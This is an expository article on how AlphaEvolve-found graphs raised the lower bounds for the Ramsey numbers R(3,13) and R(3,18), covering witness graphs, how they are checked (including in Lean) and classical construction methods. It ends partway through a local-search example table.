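# AlphaEvolve's lower bounds for the Ramsey numbers R(3,13) and R(3,18)

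## Ramsey numbers and how a single graph proves a lower bound

The Ramsey numbers R(3,13) and R(3,18) are whole numbers from graph theory, the mathematics of networks. Nobody knows their exact values, but mathematicians have a lower and an upper bound for each. In March 2026, Nagda, Raghavan and Thakurta, researchers at Google and Google DeepMind, reported in *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures* that they had raised the lower bound for R(3,13) from 60 to 61 and the lower bound for R(3,18) from 99 to 100. They used AlphaEvolve, a coding agent in which a language model writes and rewrites programs, in this case programs that search for graphs. The upper bounds stayed at 68 and 120.

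The same three had already tried AlphaEvolve on the question of how hard it is to solve certain optimization problems approximately, and described that work in *AI as a research partner* (2025). At the time, Prabhakar Raghavan was Google's chief technologist, Abhradeep Thakurta was a staff research scientist at Google DeepMind, and Ansh Nagda was a student researcher.

The first version of their Ramsey paper, dated 10 March 2026, improved the lower bounds for five Ramsey numbers: R(3,13), R(3,18), R(4,13), R(4,14) and R(4,15). A revision added R(4,16), whose bound rose from 170 to 174, and R(4,18), whose bound rose from 205 to 209. Cremer (2026), in *Lower bounds for Ramsey numbers*, gives the count as nine for the version of 21 April. Only R(3,13) and R(3,18) concern graphs in which triangles are forbidden, as the 3 indicates. The others begin with a 4 and allow triangles.

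### Graphs, cliques and independent sets

A graph consists of points, called vertices, and lines, called edges, each of which joins two different vertices. At most one edge joins any two vertices. Only which vertices are joined matters, so the points can be drawn anywhere and the lines can cross. A graph on n vertices is therefore determined by whether each of its n(n − 1)/2 pairs of vertices is joined. There are 1,770 pairs for 60 vertices and 4,851 for 99.

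A clique is a set of vertices with an edge between every two of them, and a clique of three vertices is a triangle. An independent set is a set of vertices with no edge between any two of them. The independence number of a graph G, written α(G), is the size of its largest independent set. For example, a square, with its corners as vertices and its sides as edges, has no triangle. Its independence number is 2, because opposite corners form an independent set but any three corners include two that share a side.

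The Ramsey number R(r,s) is the smallest n such that every graph on n vertices contains a clique of r vertices or an independent set of s vertices. Frank Ramsey proved in 1930 that such an n exists for every r and s. When r = 3, the clique is a triangle. It is easy to avoid triangles alone by leaving out all the edges, or large independent sets alone by including all of them. Avoiding both is harder because removing an edge to break a triangle may create a larger independent set, and it is impossible once the graph has R(3,s) or more vertices.

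R(3,13) is the smallest n for which every graph on n vertices has a triangle or 13 vertices with no edges among them. R(3,18) is defined the same way, with 18 in place of 13.

Many papers, including Cremer's, state the same definition in terms of colours. A complete graph has an edge between every two vertices, and each edge is coloured red or blue. The red edges correspond to the edges in the first definition, and the blue ones to the missing edges. R(r,s) is then the smallest n such that every red and blue colouring of the complete graph on n vertices contains a red clique of r vertices or a blue clique of s vertices. This version makes it obvious that R(r,s) equals R(s,r), because one can swap red and blue.

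### Why R(3,3) is 6

In the smallest interesting case, often posed as a puzzle about a party, any six people include three who all know one another or three who are all strangers to one another. UC San Diego's *The Math Problem That Took Nearly a Century to Solve* presents it this way. The complete proof fits in two paragraphs.

The five-cycle graph shows that five people are not enough, so R(3,3) is at least 6. Its vertices, numbered 0 to 4, form a ring, with an edge from each to the next and from 4 back to 0. A triangle containing vertex 0 would need an edge between its two neighbours, 1 and 4, and there is none. By rotation, the same is true of every other vertex, so the ring has no triangle. The pairs with no edge between them (0 and 2, 2 and 4, 4 and 1, 1 and 3, 3 and 0) also form a ring of five. An independent set of three vertices in the first ring would be a triangle in the second,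 which has no triangles either.

Every graph on six vertices contains a triangle or an independent set of three vertices. Any vertex v in such a graph either has edges to at least three of the other five vertices or has no edge to at least three of them. If v has edges to a, b and c, then either two of these, say a and b, are joined by an edge and form a triangle with v, or no two are joined and a, b and c form an independent set. If v has no edge to a, b or c, then either two of these, say a and b, are not joined and form an independent set with v, or every two are joined and a, b and c form a triangle. So R(3,3) is at most 6, and hence exactly 6.

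This second half is a fair exercise for a good school pupil. Radziszowski (1994) notes in *Small Ramsey Numbers*, a survey of known values and bounds, that equivalent tasks appeared in Hungary's Kürschák competition in 1947 and the American Putnam competition in 1953. The survey reached its eighteenth revision on 24 April 2026.

### One graph for a lower bound, every graph for an upper bound

The first half of that proof gives one graph, while the second covers all 32,768 ways of placing edges among six numbered vertices without examining any of them individually. A proof of any other Ramsey number's exact value has the same two parts.

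A (3,k)-graph is a graph with no triangle and no independent set of k vertices, so its independence number is at most k − 1. The five-cycle, for example, is a (3,3)-graph. A (3,k)-graph on n vertices proves that R(3,k) is at least n + 1 and is called a witness for that bound. Deleting vertices from the witness never creates a triangle or an independent set of k vertices, so (3,k)-graphs exist on every number of vertices up to n. By definition, no (3,k)-graph has R(3,k) vertices, so R(3,k) must be greater than n.

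A suitable graph with n vertices proves a lower bound of n + 1. The bound of 61 for R(3,13) comes from a graph with 60 vertices, and the bound of 100 for R(3,18) comes from a graph with 99. The same rule applies when the forbidden clique is larger than a triangle. Cremer proved that R(6,8) is at least 135 by colouring the complete graph on 134 vertices, and *Ramsey number R(4,20) ≥ 252* (2026) uses a graph with 251 vertices.

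A witness proves the lower bound however it was found, even by a lucky guess or a program that nobody understands, as long as it has no triangle and no independent set of k vertices. A failed search proves nothing, since a thousand programs could all fail to find a (3,13)-graph on 61 vertices even if one exists.

For that reason, upper bounds need different methods. To prove that R(3,k) is at most n, one has to show that no (3,k)-graph on n vertices exists. This also rules out larger (3,k)-graphs, since deleting vertices from one would leave a (3,k)-graph on n vertices. But the proof must cover every graph on n vertices. Showing that R(3,13) is exactly 61, for example, would require ruling out every graph on 61 numbered vertices. There are 2^1830 of these, a number with 551 digits, and more than 10^467 remain even when graphs that differ only in their numbering are counted as the same. No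 computer can check that many, so the proof has to eliminate nearly all of them by argument first. Nagda and colleagues do not attempt this, and they point out that an upper bound, unlike a lower bound, cannot be proved by constructing a single example.

### The values that are known

Apart from trivial cases, mathematicians know the exact value of R(3,k) only for k from 3 to 9. The table gives these values from Radziszowski's survey, along with the number of different witnesses of the largest possible size for each k.

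| k | R(3,k) | Vertices in the largest (3,k)-graphs | Number of such graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 9 | 8 | 3 |
| 5 | 14 | 13 | 1 |
| 6 | 18 | 17 | 7 |
| 7 | 23 | 22 | 191 |
| 8 | 28 | 27 | 477,142 |
| 9 | 36 | 35 | 1 |

The values climb fairly steadily, but the counts in the last column vary widely. For k = 8 there are almost half a million graphs of the largest size, and for k = 9 there is exactly one. A search for a witness may therefore have very many possible targets or only one, and nobody can tell in advance which.

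Robert Greenwood and Andrew Gleason determined R(3,4) and R(3,5) in 1955, and Kéry determined R(3,6) in 1964. Charles Grinstead and Sam Roberts determined R(3,9) in 1982, ten years before Brendan McKay and Zhang Ke Min determined R(3,8).

Proving the upper bounds in these results still takes substantial computing, even with the values known. In *Verified Certificates via SAT and Computer Algebra Systems*, researchers combined a logic solver with computer algebra to prove the values of R(3,8) and R(3,9) in a form that a separate program can check line by line. For R(3,8) this took 59 hours, while a leading logic solver without the algebra had not finished after seven days. The lower bound for R(3,8) is proved by a single graph on 27 vertices.

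Nagda and colleagues also tested AlphaEvolve on the known values, and it matched all seven. Matching R(3,3) and R(3,4) is little evidence of its ability to search, because the language model reproduced those graphs from memory. From R(3,5) on, AlphaEvolve produced programs that searched for the graphs. No method can beat a known value, so a program that reported a (3,9)-graph on 36 vertices would have a bug.

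### R(3,10), the first open case

R(3,10) is either 40 or 41. Geoffrey Exoo proved the lower bound in 1989 by constructing a (3,10)-graph on 39 vertices. Angeltveit (2024) proved the upper bound in *R(3,10) ≤ 41* by showing that no (3,10)-graph on 41 vertices exists.

The proof assumes that such a graph exists and uses a computer to derive a contradiction. Deleting a vertex v and all its neighbours would leave a graph with no independent set of nine vertices, since adding v to such a set would make an independent set of ten. The remainder would therefore be a (3,9)-graph. Angeltveit showed that for at least one choice of v it would have 32, 33 or 34 vertices and unusually few edges. He then compiled a complete list of such graphs, about 1.6 billion of them, which first required processing some 150 billion smaller graphs. Finally, he tried to restore the missing vertices to each graph on the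 list, and no attempt succeeded. The computation took about three years of processor time, spread over two desktop computers and a few months. Jan Goedgebeur and Radziszowski had needed about 50 years of processor time to prove the previous upper bound, 42.

As of October 2026, the value of R(3,10) is still unknown. *Online geometric matching and segments block points* (2026), a geometry paper that uses these numbers, lists it as either 40 or 41. Angeltveit calls 40 the obvious conjecture but is not confident in it, because more than 43 million (3,10)-graphs on 39 vertices are known, and with that many it would not be very surprising if one existed on 40. If the answer is 40, it will be hard to prove with current techniques, since the corresponding list of remainders would be many orders of magnitude longer. A single (3,10)-graph on 40 vertices would prove that the answer is 41.

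## What the 60-vertex and 99-vertex graphs must satisfy, and how that is checked

The graph used to prove R(3,13) ≥ 61 has 60 vertices, no triangle and no independent set of 13 vertices. The graph used to prove R(3,18) ≥ 100 has 99 vertices, no triangle and no independent set of 18 vertices. Neither graph has to meet any other condition, such as being symmetric.

The independence number can be at most 12 for the 60-vertex graph and at most 17 for the 99-vertex graph. For the 60-vertex graph it must be exactly 12. If it were 11 or less, the graph would be a (3,12)-graph on 60 vertices, which cannot exist because Radziszowski's survey gives 59 as an upper bound for R(3,12). The same argument does not rule out a smaller value for the 99-vertex graph, since the upper bound for R(3,17) is 109. But an independence number of 16 would raise the lower bound for R(3,17) from 92 to 100, so 17 is far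 more likely.

### Why the two requirements conflict

Suppose a 60-vertex graph consists of 12 groups of five, and its only edges join every two vertices in the same group. An independent set can contain at most one vertex from each group, so it has at most 12 vertices. But each group contains ten triangles, so the graph has 120.

Removing five of the ten edges in each group to leave a five-cycle eliminates these triangles. But the largest independent set in a five-cycle has two vertices, so the largest across all 12 groups now has 24. Reducing that back to 12 requires adding edges between the groups without creating new triangles.

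A triangle-free graph with more edges does not necessarily avoid large independent sets. The triangle-free graph with the most edges on 60 vertices consists of two groups of 30, with every vertex in one group joined to every vertex in the other. It has 900 edges, but each group is an independent set of 30.

Placing edges at random does not work either. A witness must have no triangles and no independent sets of 13 vertices, and the table gives the average number of each in a random 60-vertex graph.

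| Edges | Average edges at each vertex | Average number of triangles | Average number of independent sets of 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 210 | 7 | 56 | 215 million |
| 360 | 12 | 286 | 65,000 |
| 720 | 24 | 2,300 | 0.000003 |

These averages come from simple counting. With 360 edges, about one pair of vertices in five is joined by an edge. Any three vertices have about one chance in 120 of forming a triangle, and there are 34,220 ways to choose three. Any 13 vertices have only about one chance in 79 million of having no edge among their 78 pairs, but there are more than five trillion ways to choose 13. With 720 edges, a random graph almost certainly has no independent set of 13 vertices, but it has about 2,300 triangles on average. The 99-vertex case is similar. A random graph with 841 edges has, on average, about 815 triangles and 3.4 million independent sets of 18 vertices.

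A witness may remain a witness after some edges are added or removed. Adding an edge never creates an independent set, so one can keep adding edges until any further edge would close a triangle. One can also remove edges until any further removal would create an independent set that is too large. Przybocki, Mackey and colleagues (2026) study graphs in which no edge can be added or removed without breaking one of these conditions. They call such graphs doubly saturated, a property that a witness does not need to have. The five-cycle is an example, because any extra edge closes a triangle, and removing any edge leaves a five-vertex path whose two ends and middle form an independent set of three. They used a logic solver and code written by a language model to find infinite families of doubly saturated graphs, which answered a question that Grinstead and Roberts had asked in 1982.

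### How many edges the graphs can have

A vertex's neighbours are the vertices it shares an edge with, and its degree is the number of neighbours it has. In a triangle-free graph, the neighbours of any vertex form an independent set, because an edge between two of them would complete a triangle. Every vertex therefore has degree at most 12 in the 60-vertex graph and at most 17 in the 99-vertex graph.

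This also limits the total number of edges. Adding up the degrees counts every edge twice, so the 60-vertex graph has at most 60 × 12 / 2 = 360 edges, out of 1,770 pairs of vertices. For the 99-vertex graph, 99 × 17 / 2 is 841.5, so it has at most 841 edges out of 4,851 pairs, and at least one vertex has a degree below 17. Both graphs are therefore sparse, with edges between at most about 20% of the pairs in the smaller graph and 17% in the larger.

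The non-neighbours of a vertex give a lower limit on its degree. Deleting a vertex and all its neighbours lowers the limit on independent sets by one, as in Angeltveit's proof about R(3,10). If the vertex has degree d in the 60-vertex graph, the remaining graph is a (3,12)-graph on 59 − d vertices, so R(3,12) is at least 60 − d.

The best known lower bound for R(3,12) is 53. Removing a vertex of degree 7 and its neighbors from the 60-vertex graph would leave a (3,12)-graph on 52 vertices, which matches that bound. Removing a vertex of degree 6 and its neighbors would leave a (3,12)-graph on 53 vertices and raise the bound to 54, and a vertex of lower degree would raise it further.

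Deleting a vertex of degree d and its neighbours from the 99-vertex graph leaves a (3,17)-graph on 98 − d vertices, so R(3,17) is at least 99 − d. The best known lower bound for R(3,17) is 92. A vertex of degree 7 would again match the record, and one of degree 6 would raise it to 93.

No theorem rules out a vertex of degree 6 or less in either graph, but one would probably have been noticed, because degrees are quick to count and such a vertex would also improve the lower bound for R(3,12) or R(3,17). The April 2026 revision of Radziszowski's survey includes the new bounds for R(3,13) and R(3,18) and still gives 53 for R(3,12) and 92 for R(3,17). So every vertex in both graphs very probably has a degree of at least 7. If so, the 60-vertex graph has between 60 × 7 / 2 = 210 and 360 edges.

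For the 99-vertex graph, deleting two vertices instead of one can tighten the lower limit. Deleting two non-adjacent vertices and all their neighbours leaves a (3,16)-graph, because an independent set of 16 in the remainder would grow to 18 when the two vertices were put back. The best known lower bound for R(3,16) is 82. If the two vertices had 15 or fewer distinct neighbours in total, the remainder would have at least 99 − 2 − 15 = 82 vertices and would raise that bound to 83.

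Unless the graph also contains a subgraph that would set this record, any two non-adjacent vertices together have at least 16 different neighbours. Two vertices of degree 7 together have at most 14, so they must be adjacent. Three vertices of degree 7 would then form a triangle, which the graph cannot contain, so at most two vertices have degree 7 and the other 97 have degree at least 8. The graph therefore has at least (97 × 8 + 2 × 7) / 2 = 395 edges.

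### Counting the triangles

Programs usually store a graph as an adjacency matrix, a square table with a row and a column for every vertex. The entry in row u and column v is 1 if an edge joins u and v, and 0 otherwise. A checking program should first confirm that the table describes a graph of the right kind, with 60 or 99 rows, only zeros on the diagonal (no vertex has an edge to itself), and the same entry for u and v as for v and u.

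The simplest test for triangles checks each edge in turn. For an edge between u and v, the program compares rows u and v and looks for a column where both have a 1. Such a column marks a common neighbour, which forms a triangle with u and v. If the program finds no such column for any edge, the graph has no triangle. A row of the 60-vertex graph fits into a single 64-bit word, so the program can compare two rows in one operation and finishes after at most 360 comparisons. The 99-vertex graph needs two words for each row and at most 841 comparisons.

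Matrix multiplication gives the same answer. If A is the adjacency matrix, the entry of A² in row u and column v is the number of common neighbours of u and v, and the entry on the diagonal for u is the degree of u. The diagonal entry of A³ for u is the number of ways to leave u and return after exactly three steps along edges. In three steps that is possible only by going round a triangle. Adding up the diagonal gives the trace, and each triangle contributes six to it, because a walk can start at any of the three corners and go round in either direction:

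number of triangles = trace(A³) / 6

The trace must be 0 for a witness. All the entries are whole numbers, so there is no rounding error. Even checking every set of three vertices directly would be quick, since there are only 34,220 in the 60-vertex graph and 156,849 in the 99-vertex graph.

### Searching for the largest independent set

Checking for independent sets takes more work. For the 60-vertex graph, a program could list every set of 13 vertices and look for an edge in each. There are about 5.2 × 10^12 such sets, so this brute-force check would take about an hour and a half at a billion sets per second. The 99-vertex graph has about 2.5 × 10^19 sets of 18 vertices, and checking them at the same speed would take about 800 years.

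A branch-and-bound search gives an answer that is just as certain, with far less work. It builds independent sets one vertex at a time. At every point it has a set of chosen vertices and a list of candidates, which are the vertices that could still join because they have no edge to any chosen vertex. For the 60-vertex graph it works like this:

1. Work out an upper limit on how many of the candidates could still join. If the chosen vertices plus this limit come to less than 13, give up on this branch.
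2. Otherwise pick a candidate v and look at the sets that contain it. Add v to the chosen vertices, take v and its neighbours off the list of candidates, and go back to step 1.
3. When that branch is finished, look at the sets that do not contain v. Take only v off the list, and go back to step 1.

The graph is not a witness if the search finds an independent set of 13 vertices. If the search checks every branch without finding one, no such set exists.

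The search's speed depends on how tight the limit in step 1 is. The number of candidates is a valid limit but usually a loose one. Pairing off adjacent candidates gives a tighter limit, because an independent set can contain at most one vertex from each pair. For example, 14 candidates that form seven pairs can add at most seven vertices. If the search has already chosen five, it cannot get past 12, so it can skip all 16,384 subsets of those candidates at once.

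A search for an independent set of three vertices in the five-cycle shows the method on a small scale. If the set includes vertex 0, it can't include the neighbours 1 and 4. Vertices 2 and 3 are adjacent, so at most one of them can join, and the set has at most two vertices. If the set leaves out vertex 0, the remaining vertices form two adjacent pairs, 1–2 and 3–4. The set can include at most one vertex from each pair, so it again has at most two. The search ends after considering whether to include one vertex, without checking all ten sets of three.

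This search is a proof, provided that the program works correctly. Every independent set either contains v or does not, so steps 2 and 3 together cover every case, and the search drops a branch only when it cannot contain an independent set of 13 vertices. Many programs look for cliques instead of independent sets, and they work equally well here if the graph's edges and non-edges are swapped first. In the worst case, the running time of any such search grows exponentially with the number of vertices, but graphs on 60 and 99 vertices are small for these programs.

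### Why a failed heuristic proves nothing

A faster way to look for large independent sets is to use a heuristic, a method that often finds a good answer but does not examine every possibility. The simplest one here is the greedy method, which chooses a vertex, discards its neighbours, and repeats this with the remaining vertices until none are left.

If a heuristic finds an independent set of 13 vertices in a 60-vertex graph, the graph is ruled out, and anyone can confirm this by checking that none of the set's 78 pairs of vertices is joined by an edge. If the heuristic finds only 12, the graph may still have an independent set of 13 that it missed. For example, in a star with 13 outer vertices, each outer vertex is joined to the central vertex but not to any other. A greedy search that starts at the centre discards all the outer vertices and stops with an independent set of one, although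 the outer vertices form an independent set of 13.

Repeating the heuristic makes a miss less likely but can't rule one out. A single independent set of 13 vertices, among 5.2 trillion possible sets, disqualifies the graph. If there were exactly one, a program that tried a billion sets at random would have about one chance in 5,000 of finding it. A good search for witnesses tends to produce such near misses, because it eliminates nearly all the forbidden sets before the last one. Search programs do use heuristics to discard bad graphs quickly, but proving the bound requires an exact search of the graphs that survive.

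An exact search can give a wrong answer if the program has a bug. Testing the program first on graphs whose independence number is known, or on graphs with a hidden independent set that it should find, helps catch such bugs. Running a second program that someone else wrote is better still, and the check is short enough to make this practical.

### The published graphs and the survey

Nagda and colleagues published their constructions on GitHub, so anyone can check the two graphs without running AlphaEvolve or relying on the team's software.

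In graph6, a standard text format for graphs, the 60-vertex graph would take only 296 characters and the 99-vertex graph 813. Cremer, who proved lower bounds for R(6,8) and R(8,10), uses this format and also supplies the same data as matrices, along with a checking program written in Python. Cremer also prints a hash for the matrix files, a string calculated from a file's contents, so that readers can tell whether they have the right copy. This is good practice because readers need to be sure which graph was checked.

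The April 2026 revision of Radziszowski's survey, which mathematicians in the field use as the standard record, credits both new lower bounds to Nagda and colleagues. The revision came out about six weeks after the first version of their paper.

Inclusion in the survey is still weaker evidence than running the check. The survey compiles other people's results, and some bounds it listed were later withdrawn, including one for R(3,13) that it listed in 1995. Radziszowski also points to a published construction for R(3,10) ≥ 41, which would have settled the first open case but turned out to be wrong. The April revision also has a small inconsistency, with one table giving AlphaEvolve's bound of 159 for R(4,15) and another still giving the old 158.

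### Checking witnesses in Lean

A stricter check uses Lean, a programming language in which mathematicians write proofs for a computer to verify. Its kernel, a fairly small program, checks every logical step. In *Small Ramsey numbers in Lean*, Kejriwal (2026) used Lean to check 18 published witnesses for lower bounds on Ramsey numbers, including some of AlphaEvolve's.

Kejriwal wrote a program that searches for cliques and proved in Lean that whenever it reports that a graph has no clique of a given size, the graph has none. The proof covers all graphs, so checking each witness only requires running the search on it. This removes the main weakness of an ordinary checking program, the possibility of a mistake in the search.

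Lean can run the search in two ways. Its kernel can do the calculation, which is slow but adds nothing to what one has to trust, as *Formalizing Flag Algebras in Lean* (2026) explains. Or Lean can compile the search into machine code, run it, and accept the result. This compiled evaluation was between 100 and 1,000 times faster than the kernel in *The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23* (2026), a large computer proof. But one then also has to trust Lean's compiler, the software that runs the compiled program, a C compiler, and an arithmetic library. An error in any of these could produce a wrong answer even though the proof about the search is sound.

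The kernel checked seven of Kejriwal's 18 witnesses, on up to 58 vertices, and compiled evaluation checked the other eleven, on up to 173 vertices. The largest has the same number of vertices as AlphaEvolve's witness for R(4,16) ≥ 174. AlphaEvolve's 60-vertex and 99-vertex graphs for R(3,13) and R(3,18) are too large to be among the seven, so if Kejriwal's work covers them, it checks them by compiled evaluation and not by the kernel alone.

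The 60-vertex graph has only two more vertices than the largest one the kernel checked, which suggests that a kernel check is nearly feasible, although the running time depends on more than the number of vertices. A better encoding can make a check much faster. In *Formalizing Flag Algebras in Lean*, the two largest calculations were too slow for the kernel until graphs were stored as strings of bits.

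Kejriwal also used Lean on exact values, which are harder because they require proving upper bounds too. The same project includes a full proof that R(3,6) = 18, apparently the first in a proof assistant. Its proof that R(3,7) = 23 has to assume two long parts of the published proof.

A Lean check also has limits. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post, advises readers to run some tests before they rely on Lean code written by an AI, and mentions that Lean has had a soundness bug, an error that can let a false proof through. This is a real concern for a long and intricate proof, because there may be no other practical way to check it. It matters much less for a graph on 60 or 99 vertices, since anyone can write a checking program in another language and run it on the same file.

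## How triangle-free graphs with small independent sets are built

Checking whether a 60-vertex graph is a witness is quick, but finding a witness is hard because the graph's 1,770 pairs of vertices allow 2^1770 different graphs. A few general constructions produce witnesses without any search, but the bounds they give are below the records. One construction listed by Radziszowski shows that R(3,3m + 1) ≥ 4R(3,m + 1) − 3 for every m ≥ 2. With m = 4 and R(3,5) = 14, this gives R(3,13) ≥ 4 × 14 − 3 = 53, which is eight below the current bound.

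Almost all the records for R(3,k) come from computer searches that do at least one of three things: look only at highly symmetric graphs, add a vertex to a smaller witness, or repair a flawed graph one edge at a time.

### Cyclic graphs and sum-free sets

A cyclic graph, also called circulant, has its vertices numbered from 0 to n − 1 around a ring. Two vertices share an edge exactly when their difference modulo n lies in a fixed set D. Reversing the order of subtraction turns a difference d into n − d, so D must be symmetric, containing n − d whenever it contains d. The five-cycle is the cyclic graph with n = 5 and D = {1, 4}.

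If a cyclic graph has a triangle with vertices a, b and c, then D contains x = b − a, y = c − b and their sum modulo n, x + y = c − a. Conversely, if D contains x, y and x + y, then the vertices 0, x and x + y form a triangle. The graph is therefore triangle-free exactly when the symmetric set D is sum-free, which means that no two members of D, possibly equal, have a sum modulo n that is also in D.

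In the 13-vertex graph with D = {1, 5, 8, 12}, for example, the ten possible sums of two members of D are 2, 6, 9, 0, 10, 0, 4, 3, 7 and 11 modulo 13. None of these is in D, so the graph has no triangle.

It has no independent set of five vertices either. Adding the same number to every vertex leaves all differences unchanged, so it rotates the graph onto itself. Any independent set of five could therefore be rotated to include 0. The other four members would be among the vertices not adjacent to 0, which are 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 9, 10 and 11. Edges join these eight in a ring, in the order 2, 7, 6, 11, 10, 9, 4, 3 and back to 2. The only way to choose four of them without taking two in a row is to take every second one, which gives either 2, 6, 10 and 4 or 7, 11, 9 and 3. But 2 and 10 differ by 8, so they share an edge, and so do 3 and 11. The graph is therefore a (3,5)-graph on 13 vertices, and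 R(3,5) ≥ 14.

Symmetry shortened this check, because only independent sets containing vertex 0 had to be examined, and it shortens the search even more. A difference d and its partner n − d are either both in D or both outside it, so a cyclic graph involves only about n/2 yes-or-no choices. For 13 vertices there are six choices and 64 possible sets, compared with 2^78 graphs in all. For 60 vertices there are 30 choices and about a billion sets. The members of D are the neighbours of vertex 0, so a (3,13)-graph can have at most 12 of them. That leaves 768,212 sets, all of which a desktop computer can check.

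Multiplying every vertex by a number that has no common factor with n only renumbers the graph, which further reduces the work of a search. For example, multiplying {1, 5, 8, 12} by 2 modulo 13 gives {2, 10, 3, 11}. Both sets describe the same graph with different labels, so a search needs to test only one of them.

Sum-free sets are easy to find, but most of them give poor bounds. For example, the numbers 1, 4, 7, ..., 34 form a symmetric sum-free set modulo 35. The set is sum-free because each number leaves remainder 1 when divided by 3, while the sum of any two leaves remainder 2, or 0 after subtracting 35. The resulting graph has independence number 12 but only 35 vertices, so it proves only that R(3,13) ≥ 36. A much better bound requires many more vertices without larger independent sets, which is difficult to achieve.

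### What cyclic graphs miss

The largest witness need not be cyclic. *New bounds for Ramsey numbers R(K_k − e, K_l − e)* (Goedgebeur and Van Overberghe, 2021) lists the Ramsey numbers for which some largest witness is cyclic. Among the known values of R(3,k), these are R(3,3), R(3,4), R(3,5) and R(3,9). For k = 6, 7 and 8, a search limited to cyclic graphs would give a lower bound below the true value.

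For R(3,11), a cyclic graph on 45 vertices held the record for 46 years. Exoo (2013) then dropped the requirement of symmetry in *On Some Small Classical Ramsey Numbers* and found 143,447 witnesses on 46 vertices. Of these, 141,829 have no nontrivial symmetry, and each of the others has only one.

Heiko Harborth and S. Krause published the most cited exhaustive search of cyclic graphs in 2003. According to Radziszowski's survey, they found the best lower bounds up to 102 that cyclic graphs can give. No cyclic graph on fewer than 102 vertices can improve a bound in the survey's main table, "except possibly for R(3, k) for k ≥ 13". This does not rule out a better bound for R(3,13), which falls under the exception, or for R(3,18), which is in a different table.

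Kuznetsov (2015), in *Computational lower limits on small Ramsey numbers*, covered both with a complete search of a slightly larger class, which he calls distance colourings. The corresponding distance graphs include every cyclic graph. Whether two vertices share an edge depends only on the difference between their numbers, but the numbering does not have to wrap around from the last vertex to the first. Deleting the last vertex of a distance graph leaves another distance graph, so a program can grow them all from small ones and abandon a branch as soon as a forbidden set appears. The table compares Kuznetsov's results with the largest witnesses implied by the April 2026 revision of Radziszowski's survey.

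| k | Vertices in the largest distance (3,k)-graph | Vertices in the largest known (3,k)-graph |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 48 | 52 |
| 13 | 57 | 60 |
| 14 | 63 | 66 |
| 15 | 72 | 73 |
| 16 | 78 | 81 |
| 17 | 91 | 91 |
| 18 | 97 | 99 |
| 19 | 105 | 105 |
| 20 | 108 | 110 |

So neither the new 60-vertex graph nor the new 99-vertex graph is cyclic. In a second, independent search, Goedgebeur and Van Overberghe went through the cyclic graphs on up to 64 vertices and found none that improved a bound in the survey, which at the time gave a lower bound of 60 for R(3,13). Nagda and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve's programs for both numbers nevertheless use cyclic graphs as starting points.

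Block-circulant graphs are a compromise that keeps part of the symmetry. Their vertices are arranged in several rings of equal size, and whether two vertices are joined depends only on which rings they are in and the difference between their positions. Piwakowski (1996), in *Applying Tabu Search to Determine New Ramsey Graphs*, used two rings of 29 vertices to build a (3,13)-graph on 58 vertices, one more than any cyclic graph can reach. Two such rings involve 57 yes-or-no choices, 14 within each ring and 29 between them, while a single ring of 58 involves only 29.

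### Adding one vertex to a witness

The second technique adds a vertex v to a (3,k)-graph on n vertices, leaving the existing edges alone. The only decision is which set N of vertices to make neighbours of v.

A new triangle would have to consist of v and two of its neighbours that share an edge. There is none exactly when N is an independent set. A new independent set of k vertices would have to consist of v and k − 1 independent vertices outside N. There is none exactly when N contains at least one member of every independent set of k − 1 vertices. The larger graph is therefore a (3,k)-graph if and only if N satisfies two conditions:

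- N is an independent set.
- N meets every independent set of k − 1 vertices.

The two conditions pull in opposite directions. A larger N meets more sets, but it is also more likely to contain an edge.

R(3,4) gives an example small enough to work through by hand. Take vertices 1 to 7 and the nine edges 12, 23, 34, 45, 56, 67, 15, 26 and 37, where 12 means the edge between vertices 1 and 2. The graph has no triangle and no independent set of four vertices. Its five independent sets of three vertices are 136, 146, 147, 247 and 257, and N must contain at least one vertex from each.

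N = {1, 7} works because vertex 1 is in 136, 146 and 147, vertex 7 is in 247 and 257, and no edge joins 1 and 7. N = {1, 4, 7} also works, since it contains both vertices and is one of the five independent sets. No other choice works. For example, {6, 7} meets all five sets but contains an edge, and {2, 5, 7} is independent but misses 136 and 146.

Both extensions have eight vertices and prove R(3,4) ≥ 9. They are two of the three largest (3,4)-graphs. The one with N = {1, 4, 7} is also cyclic, because after renaming vertex 8 as 0, two vertices are joined exactly when they differ by 1, 4 or 7 modulo 8. The other is the same graph without the edge between 4 and 8, and is not cyclic.

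Extension can also fail. Adding a sixth vertex to the five-cycle, with k = 3, would require an independent set N that meets all five non-adjacent pairs. Each vertex belongs to only two of those pairs, so N would need at least three vertices, but the largest independent set in the five-cycle has two. The fact that R(3,3) = 6 also implies that this extension is impossible.

For larger k, failing to extend a witness by one vertex shows only that this witness cannot be extended. Deleting any vertex from a 60-vertex witness leaves a 59-vertex witness, so every (3,13)-graph on 60 vertices is a one-vertex extension of some (3,13)-graph on 59. Given a complete list of the 59-vertex graphs, a program could find all the 60-vertex ones. Nobody has such a list for k = 13, and for k = 8 the list for 27 vertices already has 477,142 entries. Researchers therefore extend the witnesses they have.

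Adding one vertex to a 59-vertex graph involves 59 yes-or-no choices instead of 1,770, because the old edges stay fixed. The new vertex cannot be joined to both ends of an existing edge, and it must be joined to at least one member of every independent set of 12. If no choice works, one can go back a step. Goedgebeur and Van Overberghe sometimes removed a few vertices from a symmetrical graph, then added more than they had removed, trying every possible way. This did not improve any bound on R(r,s), but it did help with related numbers in which the forbidden sets are not quite cliques.

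Another option is to extend the graph in a way that creates forbidden independent sets, then repair it. Cremer started his searches by adding a copy of an existing vertex, joined to the same neighbours. In a triangle-free graph those neighbours form an independent set, so the copy creates no triangle as long as it isn't joined to the original. But adding the copy to any independent set of k − 1 vertices that contains the original produces a forbidden independent set of k vertices.

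### Repairing a graph one edge at a time

Local search drops the requirement that every graph along the way be a witness. It starts from any graph on the desired number of vertices and measures how far the graph is from being a witness with a score called the energy:

E(G) = w × (number of triangles) + (number of independent sets of k vertices)

Here w is a positive weight. The energy is zero exactly when G is a (3,k)-graph. A move flips one pair of vertices, adding the edge if it is missing and removing it if it is present.

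Adding an edge between u and v destroys every independent k-set that contains both, but creates a triangle for each neighbour they share. Removing the edge destroys every triangle that contains it, but creates an independent k-set for each independent set of k − 2 other vertices, none of them adjacent to u or v.

The simplest rule accepts only flips that lower the energy, and it soon gets stuck. This happens on the seven-vertex graph above if we add vertex 8 as a copy of vertex 4, with neighbours 3 and 5, and set w to 1. The table shows one route from the resulting graph to a witness.

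| Neighbours of vertex 8 | Triangles | Independent sets of four | Energy |
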